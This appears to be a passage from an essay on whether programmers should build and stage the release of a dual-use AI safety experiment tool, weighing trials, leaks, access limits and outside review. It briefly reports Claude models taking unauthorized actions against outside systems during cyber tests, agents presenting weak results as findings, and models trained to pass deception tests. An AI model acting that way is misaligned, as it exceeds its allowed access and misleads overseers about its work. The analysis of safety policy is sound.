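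After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It restarted the external tests after asking testers to seal off the test environment by default, tell the model exactly what is off limits, and monitor each run so that they can end it. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some tasks stayed on hold until people could review them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic was one of two companies that had now paused work over safety. Because Anthropic tied the restart to specific fixes, it had a basis for resuming other than its own eagerness to do so.

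Anthropic's record on longer-term promises is less encouraging. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to stop training if its models reached a certain level of capability and it couldn't be certain they would be safe, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made little sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

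Anthropic (2026) also gave ambiguous evidence as a reason. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the danger was low, but passing didn't show that the danger was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies ended. If safe and dangerous models both pass a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a trigger that depends on the test will fire for both or for neither.

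Anthropic says it put the stricter safeguards in place when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also declined to define the safeguards for later levels so loosely that they would be easy to meet. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of the industry-wide recommendations were Anthropic's own commitments in the old policy.

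There is a reasonable case for replacing a trigger that doesn't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. But if a company drops its promise to stop once stopping becomes difficult, it does what the promise was meant to prevent, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was necessary or just convenient. Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by July. A team that expects to revise its triggers could apply each change only to evidence that arrives later, so that it can't move the threshold after seeing a bad result.

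Anthropic has also slowed down without a trigger. In November it paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive and said no security or safety risk had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. Because that promise depends on the company's own belief, it is harder to check than one tied to a test result and protects less against motivated reasoning.

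### What carries over to a shared tool

These decisions concern models and tests that a company controls, but our programmers would have very little control over their code after publishing it. OpenAI could stop a training run in hours and restart it eleven days later. The programmers could stop maintaining the tool, but strangers would keep their copies. Suppose future maintenance accounts for a quarter of the tool's effect. If the programmers are 67% confident that the tool is harmful, keeping it private would have lowered the average chance of catastrophe by 0.67 percentage points, while ending maintenance lowers it by only 0.17.

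The companies were also answering an easier question. They needed to know whether a model was safe to run or release, which monitoring and tests can partly reveal. None of the pauses depended on a finding that developing the model made an AI catastrophe more likely overall.

The team can still borrow the rule of pausing when results are unclear, and the practice of stating what has to change before work resumes. Its triggers should depend on things it can observe, such as the results of the controlled comparison or of a survey of who wants the tool. Most of these triggers should apply before publication, because later evidence may reverse the verdict without undoing much of the harm.

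## Can staged release make building permissible?

Besides releasing their experiment runner or keeping it to themselves, the programmers could build it, let a few people try it in private, and publish it only if the trial goes well. Software developers call this a *staged release*. The team can still decide against publishing, so building may be permissible even when publishing straight away isn't.

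### What a trial is worth

In the earlier example, a perfectly reliable year of study cut the average danger from 10% to 9% when the odds were even. An equally reliable private trial would do the same, and the table shows why.

| | Tool helps | Tool harms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Keep private | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A trial lets the programmers choose the better entry in each column. Otherwise, they have to choose a single row, and both rows average 10%.

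The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain why using a similar table: the average of each column's best entry is never lower than the highest row average. Evidence is free in this sense if getting it uses no resources and doesn't change the outcomes. If a friend tells you how a novel ends, that evidence isn't free, because you will enjoy the book less.

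Real trials sometimes give the wrong result. If this one gives the right result 75% of the time, the team releases a helpful tool in 37.5% of cases and a harmful one in 12.5%. The average danger then falls by 0.375 × 2 − 0.125 × 2 = 0.5 percentage points.

A tool can also leak after the team decides to keep it private. Suppose the trial is perfect, but a harmful tool leaks with probability q. Half the time, the tool is helpful and lowers the danger by two points. The other half, it is harmful and has a chance q of raising the danger by two points. The average danger therefore falls by 1 − q points, or 0.7 points if the chance of a leak is 30%. We still have to subtract the trial's downsides, such as the delay and any harm the testers do.

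The gain depends on how accurately the trial shows whether the tool helps or harms, whether the team can stop a withheld tool from spreading, and whether it will act on a bad result. If the trial is right with probability a, a withheld tool leaks with probability q, and the team ignores a bad result with probability r, the gain at even odds is (2a − 1)(1 − q)(1 − r) points. With a trial that is right 75% of the time, a 20% chance of a leak and a 25% chance that the team ignores a bad result, the gain is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.3 points. If any of the three factors is zero, the trial achieves nothing, so a team that will publish whatever happens can't justify building by promising to run a trial first.

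### Trials and the earlier rules

The programmers can reasonably hold any credence from 40% to 60% that the tool helps, and without a trial, maximality permits them either to release it or to keep it private. A trial that is right 75% of the time and has no leaks changes what maximality permits.

| Credence that the tool helps | Keep private | Release now | Release only after a good trial |
|---|---|---|---|
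| 40% | 10% | 10.4% | 9.7% |
| 60% | 10% | 9.6% | 9.3% |

The trial gives the lowest danger throughout the range. If running it adds less than 0.3 percentage points of danger, maximality now rules out both releasing the tool untested and abandoning it. This holds only if the trial is right more than 60% of the time. Teams that know less need more accurate trials. A team whose credences ran from 20% to 80%, for example, would need one that was right more than 80% of the time.

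A trial can also help a team meet a stricter rule against doing harm. Suppose harm the team causes counts three times as much as harm it prevents. If the team has a 50% credence that the tool is beneficial on balance, a trial that is right 75% of the time only breaks even. At a credence of 40%, the trial has to be right about 82% of the time before building is better than doing nothing.

The risk of a leak is a stronger reason against building when a team is pessimistic about its tool. If the team has 40% credence that the tool is net beneficial, even a perfect trial is worse than never building when the chance of a leak is above two thirds. That chance may be high for a tool as short as Karpathy's script, since a tester could reveal most of it by describing how it works.

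### When a trial leaves the team less sure

Good's theorem assumes that people have a single credence. If they have a range of credences, new evidence can widen the range, which philosophers call *dilation*. In an example from Bradley and Steele, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss decides which urn you draw from. Before you learn the result, the chance of black is 50%, because any shortage of black marbles in one urn means an equal surplus in the other. Once you learn which urn the coin picked, the chance of black could be anything from 0% to 100%.

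The same thing could happen to our programmers. Suppose a trial will show whether their tool mostly speeds up experiments or theory, and both results are equally likely. The tool helps only if it speeds up the kind of work that alignment depends on, and the programmers' credence that alignment depends on experiments rather than theory runs from 30% to 70%. Before the trial, their credence that the tool helps is exactly 50%. Afterwards, that credence runs from 30% to 70%, whichever result they get.

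Under some decision rules, the team should then refuse the trial. Suppose the tool would change the chance of catastrophe from 10% to either 7% or 12%, and releasing it untested gives an average of 9.5%. After either trial result, the average ranges from 8.5% to 10.5%. A team that judges each act by its worst reasonable probability would then keep the tool private and accept the 10% chance. If it foresaw this, it would pay to avoid the trial. Bradley and Steele doubt that this could be money well spent. They show that a permissive rule like maximality sometimes allows people to refuse free evidence but never requires it, which they count in the rule's favour.

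If we think of the range of credences as a committee, no member thinks the trial would make things worse. A member who is 70% confident that alignment depends on experiments would release the tool only if it speeds up experiments, and would expect an average danger of 9.25%. A member who is 30% confident would do the opposite and expect the same reduction in danger, so both want the trial even though they disagree about which result would favor release.

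The philosopher Roger White takes dilation as a sign that something is wrong with imprecise credences. If you know that you will have a wide range of credences whatever you learn, he argues, you should have that range already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* answers that the two possible results lead to different beliefs, even though the ranges look the same, because each committee member's credence rises after one result and falls after the other. It adds that a narrow range doesn't always reflect a lot of evidence. The programmers, for example, had a credence of exactly 50% because the two possibilities were symmetrical, even though nobody had studied the tool.

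The committee should choose tests whose results all its members would interpret the same way. For example, if capabilities researchers love the tool and safety researchers can't find a use for it, every member should become more worried.

### What a small trial misses

Even a well-chosen test may reveal little about what happens when thousands of people have the tool. If one user in a thousand would do something disastrous with it, a trial with ten users has about a 1% chance of including such a person, but a group of 10,000 will almost certainly include at least one.

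Some effects can't appear in a private trial. A 2017 trial of training on human feedback would have shown that models followed instructions better, but not how investors and rival companies would respond to ChatGPT five years later. A good result may even be a reason for caution, since a tool that testers find very useful will probably also attract careless laboratories.

First impressions of a tool can also mislead. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes a developer who tried AI software that builds an application from a short description. The developer found it magical at first but lost enthusiasm over the next few hours. Demski suspects that the software worked best on the simple examples people try first. He expects later tools to impress people for days or weeks before the faults show. If he is right, trials may have to last longer as tools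 improve.

### Limiting access

The team could give the tool only to safety researchers, either for the trial or permanently. Even without a trial, this can change whether building is permissible. Suppose limited access preserves 60% of the possible benefit and only 20% of the possible harm, so that the chance of catastrophe becomes 8.8% if the tool helps and 10.4% if it harms. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 9.6%. On these figures, limited access is better than never building if the team's credence that the tool helps is above 25%, and open release is better still only if that credence is above about 67%.

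The difficulty with staged release is keeping access limited. Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, compares sharing powerful findings with a few trusted groups to keeping smallpox samples in secure laboratories, but admits that the analogy is imperfect. Software is harder to contain than a virus that must be kept in a freezer, because a tester can copy it in seconds or rebuild it from memory.

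More testers make a trial more reliable but also a leak more likely. The next table assumes that each tester has a 1% chance of leaking a tool the team decides to withhold. The reliability figures are invented.

| Testers | Chance the trial is right | Chance of a leak | Cut in average danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.27 points |
| 50 | 80% | 39% | 0.36 points |
| 200 | 90% | 87% | 0.11 points |

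The team could reduce leaks by running the tool on its own computers, so that testers send in experiments without receiving the code. The team could then cut off everyone's access within a minute. But it would have to pay for the computing, and testers may not want the team to see their unpublished research.

Anyone staging a release also has to decide who counts as a safety researcher. Many safety researchers work for the companies that build the most capable models. When interpretability researchers debated publication in 2023, some suspected that teams inside these companies were under pressure to find things that would help their colleagues, while others thought such teams chose their own research. How people promise to use the tool is therefore more relevant than their job title. One proposal at the time was a network across several organisations whose members would share findings freely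 and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Such networks favour people who already know each other, so a student with a good idea but no contacts would not have access.

### Withholding methods

The researchers in the 2023 debate recommended choosing who sees a finding based on its risk. The options were a small trusted circle, a specialist forum where many readers care about safety, a public preprint, or a conference. Foundational insights into how networks work need the most caution, because they can change how people design and train models. Another example of something already known carries very little risk. The researchers advised people to be cautious by default and to ask someone more experienced if they were unsure. They also told beginners not to worry much, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

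For a tool, the equivalent is to publish its results without the code or the method. This gives up a lot, since other people can't build on the work or find its mistakes. Withholding the method may not protect much either. Some methods fit in one sentence, such as telling a model to think step by step, and the critic who called Redwood's plan a bad bet warns that even vague details can let others reproduce a technique.

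Neel Nanda thought that if publishing some research would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. That is a fair challenge to a team that plans to keep its methods secret forever, but it applies less to a staged release, because the team doesn't yet know whether publishing would do harm.

### Narrowing the tool

The team could restrict what the tool is good for instead of who gets it. Demski (2024) argues in *LLMs for Alignment Research* that companies should try to make their language models more useful for safety research than for capabilities research. He found the models of the time helpful for programming but almost useless for the mathematical philosophy he works on, even though both involve turning ordinary language into something formal.

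His main proposal is to pair engineers with safety researchers. The engineers build tools, and the researchers test them on their own problems and report what goes wrong. He wants the researchers to have an approach to safety other than automating safety research, since otherwise the project has no independent goal to serve. He also suggests software that lets a researcher mark the faulty part of an answer, choose a correction and see how it would change the model's other answers before accepting it.

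A commenter objected that people who plan data centres would also like an AI that can collaborate on complex problems. Demski replied that the objection applied more to some parts of his proposal than others. He thought feedback from safety researchers would mostly improve a model at their kind of work, while better feedback software could help in any field. He worried more that connecting models to proof-checking programs would be a general advance.

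Our team could make a similar list. Its tests for deception are narrow, but the loop that runs experiments is general, because anyone with the code can replace the safety score with another one. Narrowing therefore works best if the team leaves the loop out, but then safety researchers lose it too. Some won't be able to use what remains, especially if they are working on problems the team didn't foresee.

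### Tools against convincing mistakes

Demski later argues for sharing some dual-use tools widely. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* he considers the danger from "slop", AI output that looks right but isn't. Suppose developers ask an AI how to make its more powerful successors safe, and it produces a convincing plan with a flaw nobody notices. They follow the plan, keep building, and discover the flaw too late. A tool that made AI systems better at noticing and admitting their mistakes could prevent this, but only if the leading developers used it, so limiting access would give up most of the benefit.

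One commenter thought such a tool would bring dangerous AI closer by a day for every day it brought useful AI closer, because a correct understanding of complicated subjects is what current systems lack. If that were a good trade, the commenter said, safety researchers could get the same help by hibernating for six months. Demski accepts that the tool would speed up capabilities, but he doesn't think comparing the two speeds is the right test. He compares the tool to magic sneakers for a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff sooner or later. The sneakers would make the teenager faster but would also improve their reactions and judgement. Demski thinks they may be worth the risk if the aim is for the teenager to reach adulthood.

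Suppose the teenager passes 80 cliffs before growing up, with a 5% chance of falling at each, which leaves a 1.7% chance of survival. The sneakers double the teenager's speed, so there are now 160 cliffs. If they cut the chance of falling at each cliff to 1%, survival rises to 20%. If they cut it only to 3%, survival drops to 0.8%. Sneakers that double the speed have to roughly halve the danger at each cliff to keep the chance of survival the same.

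Demski calls his ideas conjectural and says they depend on developers paying attention when an AI tells them "I don't know". He agrees that if developers would continue anyway, sharing almost any such advance with them is a bad idea. He was describing the models of early 2025, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 still presented weak results as findings. The argument could support building a proof checker or a tool that looks for errors in AI research. It gives little support for building a tool that only runs experiments, because that makes everyone faster without making them more careful.

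### Outside review

The team shouldn't be the only judge of its trial, because people want to conclude that their own work is good on balance, as a commenter on Soares's *a note about differential technological development* pointed out. In 2026, the critic of Redwood's plan proposed that people who do dual-use research should invite a lot of hostile criticism, in public unless the idea itself is too dangerous to spread, and should write down in advance how they will handle dangerous information. The team's policy might name the people who see the first results, the findings that stay private, and someone outside the team who has to approve any change.

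Writing the publication policy before the trial matters because the trial can itself produce dangerous information. If the team finds that its software makes models much more capable, announcing the result would advertise the tool to the people it least wants as users. A team that waits until then to write its policy will be tempted to publish its most impressive finding. Review takes time, and each reviewer is another person who could leak the tool. Reviewers from the same small field may also share the team's blind spots.

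### Opening the tool to scrutiny

Publishing everything brings in far more critics. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right but that differences in method made them impossible to compare. Nobody could have resolved the conflict if the first two teams had kept their work private. Lan and colleagues say the lack of a standard way to audit interpretability experiments is one reason people make little use of the field's findings in areas such as medical AI.

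Software benefits in the same way. If each reader has a 1% chance of noticing a particular fault, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 50 readers will find it, and 1,000 readers almost certainly will. One participant in the 2023 debate pointed out that shared programming libraries improve through thousands of small corrections. The participant would have accepted capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for good public tools for looking inside models.

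But the same 1,000 people can also use the tool, and the team can no longer stop them. Publishing tests may also lead developers to train their models to pass those tests while other kinds of deception go unnoticed. The 2023 group therefore suggested keeping some tests in reserve.

Open publication makes most sense as the last stage, after the trial and the outside review. Before then, the team can publish its test plan and whichever results its information policy allows, and let selected critics run the tool on the team's computers. These critics will find fewer faults than the public would, but if one is serious, the team can still decide not to release the tool.
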